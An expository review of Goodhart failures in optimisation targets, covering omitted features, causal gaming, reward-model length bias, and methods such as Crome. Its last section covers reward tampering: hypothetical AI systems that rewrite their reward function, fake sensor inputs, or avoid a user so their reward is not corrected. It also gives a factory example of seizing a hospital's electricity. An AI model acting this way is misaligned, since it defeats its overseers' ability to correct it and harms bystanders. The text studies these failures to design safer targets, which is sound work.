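Maximising the target can't produce the best outcome under Minimal Balance, and it eventually makes things worse than they are now under Actual Balance. Both conditions hold at (3, 3). Only Minimal Balance holds at (2, 2), where the best state has about 3.32 of each feature, but a world with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty is still better than the present one.

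Actual Balance is the more useful test for a designer because it only requires ranking outcomes. The recommendation service's designer could ask whether a service with no diversity would be worse than today's, however much revenue it earned. If so, maximising a target that omits diversity will eventually do harm. Neither condition shows how soon the harm will begin.

These comparisons also help to decide how much a better target is worth. In Neth's example, the best state has a value of 6.64 and maximising happiness yields 4.25, so finding and maximising the true goal is worth up to about 2.40 to a designer who would otherwise maximise happiness. But a designer who starts at (3, 3) can keep a value of 6 by leaving things alone, so the better target is worth at most 0.64 to him.

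### When the optimiser partly shares the goal

An AI system's training may give it some of the designer's goal as well as a tendency to pursue high scores. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model such a system as dividing a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. Each dimension has a true weight w, and effort on it has diminishing returns. The evaluation covers only some dimensions and gives each of those a weight r. The system acts as if the weights were

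λr + (1 − λ)w for a covered dimension, and

(1 − λ)w for an omitted one,

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation rather than the designer's goal drives its behaviour.

An omitted dimension provably never gets more effort than it would in the best allocation, and it gets strictly less if every dimension receives some effort in both allocations. This is because omitted dimensions have the lowest ratio of effective weight to true weight. If one of them gained effort, every other dimension would have to gain too, and the total would exceed the budget.

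Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one dimension and gives it its true weight. The best allocation splits effort equally. With λ = 0.5, the omitted dimension gets 20% of the effort and total quality is 5% below its best. With λ = 0.9, it gets 1% and the loss is 23%. As λ approaches 1, the omitted dimension's share falls to zero, as in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. An optimiser that partly shares the goal therefore neglects the omitted dimension less, but still gives it too little effort.

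Wang and Huang's proof doesn't establish their claim that reward hacking is structurally inevitable. If the first unit of effort on a dimension the target omits has only a modest return, the best allocation may give that dimension nothing, and the system may then choose that allocation despite the omission. Neth gives a similar case in which the omitted feature requires so many resources and adds so little value that the best state has none of it.

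A single overall score can cover every dimension of quality, although they also argue that it covers only one. The goal in their model is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, and a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. Coverage depends on whether the score responds correctly to each feature, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports.

They propose a practical measure, a distortion index for each dimension, which is its effective weight divided by its true weight. They claim that a covered dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1, but this doesn't follow. If three dimensions each have a true weight of 1, effective weights of 5.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the same square-root returns, the dimension with an index of 1.5 gets only 7% of the effort instead of a third, because most of the effort goes to the dimension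 with an index of 5.5. Designers should compare the indexes with one another, not with 1.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If half the pairs do, their formula gives at least 32 dimensions of quality for 10 tools and 2,575 for 100. An evaluator that checked three dimensions per tool would cover nearly all of them with 10 tools but only about 12% with 100. These figures don't measure how much the uncovered dimensions matter. Wang and Huang suggest a suitable experiment, giving the same model more tools and measuring the quality that the evaluation omits, but they report no results.

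### Including every feature that matters

Adding the missing features to the target helps when the model is too simple, but the designer needs to know which features matter and how to measure them. The weights can sometimes be rough, as Neth's example shows. The table gives the outcome when the target includes both features but puts too much weight on happiness.

| Weight on happiness relative to beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | Goal |
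|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| Beauty omitted | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A designer who starts at (3, 3) gains from optimisation as long as he overweights happiness by less than a factor of four. These results depend on happiness becoming much harder to increase as it grows, which limits how far the optimiser goes.

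If a feature is too hard to value, the designer may be able to hold it constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if every omitted feature stays at its starting value, a suitable target equals the goal in every state still allowed. In Neth's example, holding beauty at 3 would stop the optimiser at 6.58, before the goal starts to fall. The designer does not need to give beauty a weight, but somebody still has to know that beauty matters and detect changes in it.

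A target can also fail by including something that doesn't matter. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the score for each of three possible answers is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
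| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score and acceptability are positively correlated at the start, when average acceptability is 0.74. Training with a moderate KL penalty (β = 0.05) raises the average to about 0.86, mostly by replacing B with A. With a much weaker penalty (β = 0.005), the average falls to about 0.55 because C becomes the most likely answer. An exact maximiser always picks C, the least acceptable answer.

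Even a target that depends on every relevant feature, and on nothing else, can rank the worst state first. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes a railway junction with two trains and two switches. If both trains turn, they crash. People value the four switch settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for the crash. A target that matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash depends on both switches and is correct for three of the four settings, yet maximising it makes the trains crash.

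Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test of a target must be to exclude such cases. If values run from 0 to 1 and people consider no state perfect, a single wrong value can make a target disastrous, however many states there are. If people consider some states perfect, a disastrous target must also undervalue all of those, so with 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, it needs at least 101 errors. These results show that a disastrous target can pass the test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one.

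### Diminishing returns and caps

Building diminishing returns into the target helps when the true relation is curved and the designer would otherwise have treated it as linear. Suppose two features share 10 units of resource, and the goal is the sum of their square roots. Maximising a target that adds the two amounts, with 10% too much weight on the first, puts all 10 units into the first feature. The goal is then 3.16, compared with a best possible 4.47. If the target uses square roots instead, the same error in the weight lowers the goal by only about 0.1%.

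The designer needs to know roughly how fast the returns diminish. Raising each amount to the power of 0.9, which makes returns diminish much more slowly than a square root does, still gives a goal value of 4.35 with the 10% error. But if the designer gives the first feature twice its proper weight, the 0.9 power gives only 3.26, while the square root gives 4.24.

Giving a target diminishing returns doesn't protect the features it omits. The proof that omitted features fall to their minimum applies to any target that keeps rising with its included features, however slowly.

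A flat cap on each feature breaks that proof, because once happiness reaches the cap, sacrificing beauty no longer raises the target. Suppose the designer in Neth's example caps the credit for happiness at 3.5. Starting from (3, 3), the optimiser can reach the cap without reducing beauty, for a total of 6.5. But a state with 3.5 of happiness and no beauty scores the same on the target, so the target doesn't reward preserving beauty. The cap also has to suit the available resources, because happiness can reach a cap of 4 only if beauty falls to 2 or less.

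### How a bounded target can still reward extreme action

Capping the reward removes the incentive to produce more than enough, but not the incentive to become more certain of producing enough. Suppose a system that runs a factory scores 1 if it delivers at least 100 parts by Friday and 0 otherwise. An ordinary plan succeeds 99% of the time. Another plan also diverts a nearby hospital's electricity supply to guard against a power cut, and succeeds 99.99% of the time. A system that maximises its average score will prefer the second plan, even though it gains nothing from delivering more than 100 parts.

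The extreme plan raises the chance of success by only 0.0099, so a weak optimiser may hardly favour it. Cross and colleagues describe an optimiser that multiplies the probability of each option by e^(kM), where M is the option's score and k is the optimising power. If the options are the factory's two plans, scored by their chance of success, this optimiser favours the extreme plan by a factor of about 2.7 when k = 100 and about 20,000 when k = 1,000. A bounded target can therefore look safe in a trial and still produce extreme action under a stronger optimiser.

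A penalty of more than 0.0099 for taking the hospital's electricity would reverse the choice. But the designer would first have to think of the hospital, so the cap does not replace coverage.

A target that gives no credit below its threshold also encourages gambling. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites studies in which animals tended to prefer variable food sources when they expected less food than they needed, and reliable ones when they expected enough. Suppose a system earns 1 for an outcome of at least 10 and nothing for anything less. It will turn down a certain 9 for a gamble with a 5% chance of 10 and a 95% chance of −100. If the target instead equals the outcome up to 10 and is flat above that, the system takes the certain 9. A cap is therefore safer when better outcomes below it still score higher.

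### Pessimism where data are thin

If the designer caps the target at the edge of the tested range, untested states can still tie with the best tested ones. A pessimistic target scores untested states lower, so it can protect against a change of regime outside the tested range even when the designer doesn't know where the change occurs.

In the earlier example, the designer had seen only scores between 0 and 5. Suppose he subtracts 2 from the target for every point by which M exceeds 5. An exact maximiser now stops at 5. If the goal drops by 20 just beyond that point, the penalty prevents that loss. But if the true relation is G = M − 0.02M², stopping at 5 gives a goal of 4.5, when M = 25 would have given 12.5. The designer can't tell from the data which case he is in. A penalty of 0.5 per point would be too small to stop the maximiser, because each further point of M would still raise the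 penalised target by 0.5.

A penalty on states unlike the tested ones passes the exchange test if the record of tested states is fixed, since a stronger optimiser faces the same penalty. But the designer has to recognise which states are unlike the tested ones. This is easy with one feature but much harder with many, because a state can lie within the tested range of every feature and still combine them in a way nobody has tried.

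Taking the lowest score from several models, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues did, is another form of pessimism, but it works only if at least one model gives the bad state a low score. If all the models omit beauty, losing it won't lower any of their scores.

Pessimism about an optimiser is useful only if the designer can rule out some of the worst possibilities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a designer who knows that a robot will raise the target but assumes the worst about everything else. As far as he knows, the robot could reduce an omitted feature enormously for a tiny gain in the target, so the best he can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately. To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted features only when this helps to raise the target.

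### Revising the target as states change

A target that works near the present state may stop working as the optimiser changes the world, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating it. They define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in the goal from a small increase in the feature, divided by the resources the increase requires. At each update, the target should include the features with the highest sensitivities. If the optimiser is efficient, any rise in that target near the current state also raises the goal.

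In Neth's example, suppose the world starts at (2, 3) and the target can include only one feature. Happiness has twice the sensitivity of beauty, so the designer makes happiness the target. The guarantee lasts until the sensitivities are equal at (3, 3), where the goal has risen from 5 to 6. Stopping there leaves the goal below its maximum of 6.64, but keeping happiness as the target to the end would reduce it to 4.25.

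Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a stronger result by holding all the omitted features constant between revisions. If the target always contains the most and least sensitive features, the process converges on the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires the designer to measure every feature and its effect on the goal, even though the designer chose a simpler target because these were hard to measure. That objection is strong for features that nobody can measure, but weaker for those that are only expensive to measure. The recommendation service, for example, might be able to afford a survey of community well-being once a year, though not after every recommendation.

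Revision can correct an oversimplified model by re-estimating the relation at each new state. It can also respond to a change of regime, but only after the optimiser has crossed into the new region, so it works best when the damage is small and reversible. The guarantee also requires the optimiser to move slowly enough between revisions. An exact maximiser acting without delay would eliminate beauty before the designer could change its target.

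## Targets set on the outcome and not on its indicator

A target can cover every feature that matters and still fail if someone can raise a feature's recorded value without changing the feature itself. Causal Goodhart failure works this way, and protection against it depends on how the target is causally related to the goal.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to one of its direct effects. An equation computes each variable from its direct causes and a random term for everything the graph leaves out. An intervention replaces one of these equations, usually by setting the variable to a chosen value. The change passes along the arrows to the variable's effects, but not back to its causes. A variable's direct and indirect causes are upstream of it, and its direct and indirect effects are downstream.

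Consider a chain in which skill causes a test score:

score = skill + luck,

where skill and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Someone who observes a score 10 points above average should expect skill 5 points above average. Someone who adds 10 points to the score has replaced the equation for the score, but the equation for skill doesn't mention the score, so skill stays where it was. The same 10 points are worth 5 as evidence and nothing as an achievement.

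The score is an indicator, a variable that the outcome causes and people use to measure it. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* states that a designer needs the action to affect the goal and the goal to affect the measure. Its medical example is the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease. Researchers long suspected that the plaques help cause the disease and developed drugs against them. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them won't necessarily help the patient.

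### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal failures by the variable on which the designer acts.

In the first, the designer acts on a shared cause of the target and the goal. Suppose scores on two tests are correlated because the same exam technique helps with both, and a teacher trains that technique. If technique and subject knowledge vary equally, and knowledge of the two subjects is independent, the scores correlate at 0.5. Training that halves the spread in technique reduces the correlation to 0.2. Both scores may well have risen, so the training hasn't necessarily done harm. But one score now predicts the other much less well, and anyone who keeps selecting by it will gain less than before.

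In the second case, the designer acts on an intermediary between the goal and the target. For example, understanding lets a student write good answers, and good answers earn marks. A teacher who makes the class memorise model answers improves the answers directly, so marks rise without any gain in understanding and now measure memory instead.

In the third case, the designer changes the measure's value directly, like the teacher who alters test scores. An AI system that changes its own reward signal does the same.

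Selection alone can't produce causal failure, so Manheim and Garrabrant treat some mistakes about the causal graph separately from causal failure. A tutor who wrongly thinks marks cause understanding, but only selects among existing applicants, risks extra noise or a relationship between marks and understanding that breaks down at the extremes.

### Two meanings of "aim upstream"

People who warn against optimising an indicator often advise rewarding something earlier in the causal chain. This can be the outcome that causes the indicator or a cause of that outcome. For example, a school that stops rewarding marks could reward understanding (the outcome) or hours of study (a cause of it).

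Rewarding the outcome removes any benefit from acting on the indicator alone. It also rewards every way of raising the outcome, including ways the designer never thought of. But the outcome has to be measured, and any recorded number is itself an effect of what it records, so in practice the designer looks for a measure that people can't easily change except by changing the outcome.

Rewarding causes also removes the benefit of acting on the indicator, and if the causes work, raising them raises the outcome. But a person can sometimes raise the rewarded cause without improving the outcome, as when a student spends hours at a desk without learning anything. The cause may also not work at all. An employer might expect rewards for punctuality to raise productivity, but *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) cites evidence against this. If the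 target leaves out some of the causes, an optimiser will neglect them as it neglects any other omitted feature.

A target built from causes also misses the part of the outcome that the known causes don't determine. Suppose understanding is study plus aptitude, a mark is understanding plus luck, and study, aptitude and luck are independent with a variance of 1 each. If a tutor picks the applicant who has studied most out of 1,000, that applicant's understanding will be 3.24 above the mean on average. Picking the applicant with the highest mark raises this to 3.74, because marks also reflect aptitude. Using study and marks together gives 3.97, and selecting on understanding itself would give 4.58. The indicator is therefore a better target than study for selecting applicants who already understand the subject, though rewarding study may be a better way to improve their understanding.

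### Gaming and improvement

Miller and colleagues formalise the distinction between gaming and improvement. Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. When applicants learn this, some contribute more. This makes them better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if skill merely leads people to contribute. The company may not be able to tell from its existing records which is true.

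In their model, a person with features x faces a scoring rule f and chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where c is the cost of the change. The causal graph then determines what the outcome would be if the person had made that change. Improvement is the average outcome after everyone has responded minus the average before. A rule incentivises improvement if this difference is positive. Otherwise, by their definition, it incentivises gaming.

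The definition is a little coarse. A rule that everybody ignores counts as incentivising gaming, because its improvement is zero. Since improvement is an average, a rule can also count as incentivising improvement when most of the rise in scores comes without a rise in the outcome. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for people with a given set of features, which shows whose outcomes improve under the rule, but a designer still has to compare the rise in the outcome with the rise in the score.

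### How costs change the result

It would be convenient if a designer could classify a target just by checking whether its features cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues give an example in which that check fails. It has the same structure as the tutor's problem above, with study X, understanding Y and mark Z:

Y = X + aptitude

Z = Y + luck

The target is the mark alone, f(z) = z. Students can change their study by a₁ and their mark by a₂, at a cost of

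½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²).

C₁₂ describes how the two changes interact. If it is negative, making both changes together takes less total effort than making each one separately. For example, a student who knows the syllabus finds exam practice easier.

Let C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.5. At the student's best choice, the marginal cost of study equals its direct reward, which is 0, and the marginal cost of the mark equals its reward, which is 1:

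a₁ − 0.5a₂ = 0

−0.5a₁ + 1.25a₂ = 1

The solution is a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 1. Study rises by 0.5, so understanding also rises by 0.5, although the target uses only a variable downstream of understanding. The student studies because raising the mark by 1 costs 0.625 on its own but only 0.5 when study also rises by 0.5.

If C₁₂ is 0 and the other costs stay the same, the student raises the mark by 0.8 without studying more, so understanding doesn't rise. If C₁₂ is 0.5, perhaps because exam practice takes time away from study, understanding falls.

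The same equations give the result of rewarding study or understanding instead, assuming that students can change understanding only through study.

| Target | Change in understanding, C₁₂ = −0.5 | C₁₂ = 0 | C₁₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark (downstream) | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Study or understanding | +1.25 | +1 | +1.25 |

A target's effect on the outcome therefore depends on both its position in the graph and the costs of the available actions. Those costs determine whether the outcome rises or falls under the downstream target, but only how much it rises when the outcome itself is the target, at least in this model.

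This matters for the exchange test because how hard it is to manipulate a target directly depends on the optimiser. A downstream target that works only because direct manipulation is hard may stop working when someone with easier methods replaces the original optimiser. A target set on the outcome itself doesn't depend on that difficulty.

Miller and colleagues' example makes indicators look worse than they are in many real cases, because the student has to work for the whole change in the mark, including the part that better understanding would have brought anyway. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) lets a change in one variable affect those downstream of it, and assumes that people take this into account. Suppose each unit of understanding adds α to the mark, and a student can put effort a₁ into study and a₂ into working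 directly on the mark, with a₁² + a₂² at most 1. A student who wants the highest mark then divides effort between study and direct work in the ratio α to 1.

Understanding could rise by at most 1, but a target on the mark raises understanding by only 0.10 if α = 0.1, 0.71 if α = 1 and 0.95 if α = 3, even though the costs of the two actions don't interact. If the same direct change in the mark can be made at a hundredth of the cost, the gain in understanding for α = 1 falls from 0.71 to about 0.10.

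Universities use recommendation letters partly because applicants may find it hard to get a better letter without doing better research, even though the letter is only an effect of research ability. Yan and colleagues also compare two ways to prepare in mathematics. Taking courses may improve both research ability and the score on a standardised test, while practising test questions may improve only the score. Rewarding the score therefore raises research ability only if applicants find courses the better way to raise their scores.

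### Why designing incentives requires causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as discovering causal structure. Suppose a procedure could take the data and people's costs and always either find a rule that incentivises improvement or correctly report that none exists. A researcher who knew which variables were directly causally linked, but not which caused which, could use this procedure to find the direction of every link.

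The researcher can determine the direction of each causal arrow with one test. To test the link between contributions and skill, the researcher makes skill the outcome and sets the cost function so that people can freely change their contributions but nothing else. If contributions cause skill, the procedure finds a rule that raises skill. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions can't affect skill, so the procedure reports failure.

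The proof requires that, for every arrow, some change in the cause would raise the effect's average. This holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail when, for example, a cause makes the effect more variable without changing its average.

Observational records generally don't determine the direction of every arrow, so no procedure can solve all these design problems from records alone. Miller and colleagues stress that their results are "not hardness results per se". Experiments can supply the missing knowledge. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for any outcome and any costs, whereas a designer with one target may need to know the direction of only one or two arrows. A designer could also choose a good rule by luck, but without causal knowledge he would have no reason to expect it to work.

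Studying people's costs instead of the graph doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Some earlier work assumes that an action's cost increases with how much it raises the outcome, and that actions that don't raise it cost nothing. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function from data also reveals the direction of the graph's arrows.

Yan and colleagues propose that an institution learn the graph by rewarding one feature at a time and observing which other variables change as people respond. This takes only n rounds for n features under certain assumptions about the effort people need to change their features, if the institution already knows which variables are directly linked and no hidden variable affects two of them. In admissions, however, each round could take a year and would subject real applicants to a rule that may be bad for them.

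### Reward models that learn the wrong features

A reward model can learn to reward length, which may correlate with quality without causing it. A chatbot can then raise its score by adding unhelpful words.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a hidden variable, user engagement, that causes both the quality and the length of an answer. The reward model's inputs are the exact length and a noisy measurement of quality. The model learns to reward length, while a causal estimate gives length a weight near zero, which is correct because length has no effect in the simulation.

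A simple version shows why an ordinary model makes this mistake. Suppose that engagement, the remaining variation in quality, the remaining variation in length and the measurement noise each have a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of quality then gives a weight of 0.6 to the noisy measurement and 0.2 to length. Dropping length would increase the error variance from 0.60 to 0.67. The weight on length therefore helps to predict the quality of existing answers, but it becomes a mistake when the chatbot starts to choose the length.

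The target that is more accurate on existing comparisons can thus be the worse one to optimise. A user who asks for a thorough explanation does want more words, so a designer who removes all credit for length may also remove credit for part of the goal.

### Training on changes to what matters

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method that doesn't need a list of spurious features. A language model first identifies the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time, while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better answer in each pair.

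A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so these pairs alone could still teach the reward model to reward length. Crome therefore also takes pairs of answers, attaches an unrelated question to each pair and labels the two answers as tied. Neither answer helps with the new question, so neither should get credit for its length or style. Crome trains the reward model on the original comparisons, plus the rewrites and ties on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or had low confidence.

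The main test was RewardBench, a set of comparisons where the better answer is known. With one 9-billion-parameter base model, Crome chose correctly 87.8% of the time, against 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety (87.1% against 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% against 87.3%). On difficult chat comparisons, Crome did slightly better than RRM in this setting, but 3.3 percentage points worse when both used a more common type of reward model that scores each answer separately.

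Srivastava and colleagues also reworded the test cases without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its average accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the original test to the altered one, compared with 21.5% for RRM. This is a modest gain in robustness. A reward model that responded only to the causes of quality would have shown almost no fall.

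The method's theory also depends on a questionable assumption, that spurious features are never effects of the real ones. Informative answers tend to be longer because they contain more, and Srivastava and colleagues note that clarity can change length. The ties address this only partly, since a reward model could satisfy them by rewarding length only in relevant answers. Crome also relies on the language model's judgement of which attributes cause quality, although it still had better average results than RRM when a weaker language model filled that role.

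In a further test, each reward model picked the best of n answers and GPT-4 compared the picks. At n = 4, Crome beat the ordinary reward model in 28% of cases and lost in 14%. At n = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The lead grew because ties became rarer. Crome won about two-thirds of the cases with a winner at every n, so this is no evidence that its advantage grows with optimisation pressure. Best-of-n also only selects among answers the chatbot would have written anyway. Training the chatbot to maximise Crome's reward would be a much more direct test of causal failure, because the chatbot could then learn to produce the rewarded features.

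Other methods change the internals of the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected neurons when the model scores an answer, to reduce five known biases without retraining. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal information during training. It reports that the average score for preferred answers to mathematics problems barely varied with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups. This is good evidence against length bias only if the long and short answers were equally good.

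### Removing one indicator can shift pressure to another

Developers often remove a single feature from the reward, usually by penalising it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, using four random seeds for each penalty setting.

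The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have seen no problem. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

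Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could reduce accuracy by itself, and the fixed penalty may have been larger than the original bias.

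They also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The same corrected reward can have any of these effects, depending on the language model that developers train with it. RewardBench is a test of this kind, so Crome's scores on it can't show what would happen in training.

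For example, Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. But that figure pooled answers to different questions. Among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

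They recommend testing a correction on answers produced after optimisation, using at least two different starting models. They also recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to confirm that a correction had succeeded. Their checklist is also limited, because optimisation pressure can move to a feature that nobody tracks.

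### The price of measuring the outcome

Targets on the outcome tend to be slower, noisier and more expensive than targets on an indicator. Yan and colleagues point out that an admissions committee can observe research ability only after it has admitted the students, so it needs a target that predicts that ability.

The noise comes from everything else that affects the outcome in the meantime. Suppose a school compares two teaching methods, one of which improves understanding by 2 marks more than the other. If exam results have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the school needs about 400 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If it waits three years and uses a measure of later performance with a standard deviation of 20, it needs about 1,600 in each group. It can also make far fewer comparisons in a decade.

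Noise does less damage to incentives than to selection. Luck that students can't influence doesn't change which action gives the highest average score, so a student who cares only about the average will study just as much under a noisy outcome target. A cautious student may not, and an AI system that learns from its rewards will need more trials to find out which actions work.

Causes are often easier to observe than outcomes, which is probably why so many targets reward effort or attendance. A school can count hours of study this week, for example. The difficulty with such targets is establishing that the cause still produces the outcome once people pursue the cause for the reward.

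A designer who can't measure the outcome every time can use an indicator for most decisions and measure the outcome on a sample. The mathematics experiment by Rentschler and Roberts suggests that a small sample can be enough. The sample has to come from cases where the optimiser has already acted, because the old records date from when nobody was trying to raise the indicator.

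## Targets the optimiser cannot raise by changing the measurement

A sample of measured outcomes is a useful check only if the optimiser can't access the instrument that measures them. Exam candidates rarely have access to the examiners' database, but an AI system that works on a computer may have access to the program that scores it, the log the program reads, or the person who rates its work. Reward tampering means raising the target by interfering with any of these.

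In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. A system can change the reward function, which is the rule that turns information into a score, or it can change the information the rule receives. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Their definition excludes cases where a system finds a state that an intact rule overvalues.

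### Causal or adversarial failure

Tampering is a causal failure when the optimiser is only the designer's instrument. A search program that keeps whatever raises the recorded score can tamper with the record without any intent to deceive. The designer is in effect altering the record, like a teacher who alters test scores.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why it is hard to rule out actions that change the measurement. A video game player sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. A system acting in the world has no such fixed channels and is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings, so it can change its own sensor and scorer.

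The failure becomes adversarial when the system has aims of its own. It may then pursue a high score as a means to another end, such as deployment, and may wait until after testing to tamper with the measurement. A better target can remove the incentives to tamper that come from the target itself, but not those that come from the system's own aims.

Isolating or encrypting the scorer protects the measurement only from optimisers that can't break the protection. It therefore fails the exchange test, which gives the same target to an exact maximiser. Everitt and colleagues don't expect it to work indefinitely as systems become more capable. Wang and colleagues likewise expect stronger optimisation to lead from simpler kinds of reward hacking to manipulation of judges, and then of tests, logs and observation channels.

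### Tracing the paths to the reward

Everitt and colleagues look instead for targets that give the system no reason to tamper. They use influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark the system's actions and its rewards. A small one has three paths:

action → state of the world → observation → reward

action → sensor → observation → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designer wants the system to use only the first path. A system can have an incentive to influence something for the sake of the reward only if that thing lies on a path from an action to the reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum score, the system gains nothing by changing the function.

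### Judging plans by the present reward function

In Everitt and colleagues' main example, a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user corrects the function if the system passes them. The system can also change the function. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond.

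| Plan | Score by the function in force at the end | Score by the present function | Score the designer intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Make rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and gather everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Accept the correction and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A system that maximises its recorded reward chooses the second plan. The remedy is to score every future state by the reward function the system has when it makes the plan, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The system then gains nothing by changing the function, and the second plan's score falls from 3 to 1.

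This removes the incentive to inflate the reward but leaves an incentive to prevent corrections. The system's best plan is now to avoid the user and gather rocks, because if the user corrected the reward function, the system would later gather diamonds, which scores lower under its present reward function.

Everitt and colleagues remove this second incentive by making the system plan as if it would always follow its current function, even though it will follow whichever function is in force at the time. It then has no incentive to avoid the user. In their layout, the direct route passes the user, who corrects the function, and the system gathers the diamond. But it has no incentive to seek the correction either, so it would probably gather rocks if the user stood somewhere else.

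The two changes give different results under the exchange test. Scoring plans by the present function changes the target, so no optimiser has a reason to inflate the reward. Ignoring future changes to the function instead limits how the system plans. An exact maximiser that correctly predicts its own later behaviour will avoid the user. A designer who tests this target with one planner and then installs a better one may therefore lose the ability to correct the system.

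The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the system's actions. If people can read the function, the system may have a reason to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Another proposal treats what the user wants as a fixed unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The system can't change a fixed unknown, so it has no reason to rewrite the function. But it does have a reason to get more evidence, and could interrogate the user forcefully to get it. It may also ignore a valid correction if the designer gave it a wrong model of how corrections relate to what the user wants.

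### Scoring believed states instead of observations

Even an unchanged reward function can receive false information. In another version of the example, the system sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and can add fake diamonds to its own view. A target defined over observations counts these fakes. Defining the target over states of the world would avoid this, but no program can read those states directly.

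Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to apply the reward function to the system's beliefs. To predict what it will see next, a system may need to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even after it has covered its view with fakes. If its beliefs track the real diamonds, adding a fake doesn't make it believe that there is another diamond in the goal area, so the target doesn't rise.

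Computing reward from the system's beliefs removes the incentive to corrupt the sensor, provided that the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the system still has an incentive to form beliefs that the function interprets wrongly. A system that takes account of its own future changes may also have an incentive to prevent improvements to its predictive model, since a new model could lead it to act differently.

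The beliefs must also include the relevant facts. If no later observation could reveal whether the task is complete, training a model only to predict observations does not reward it for representing this.

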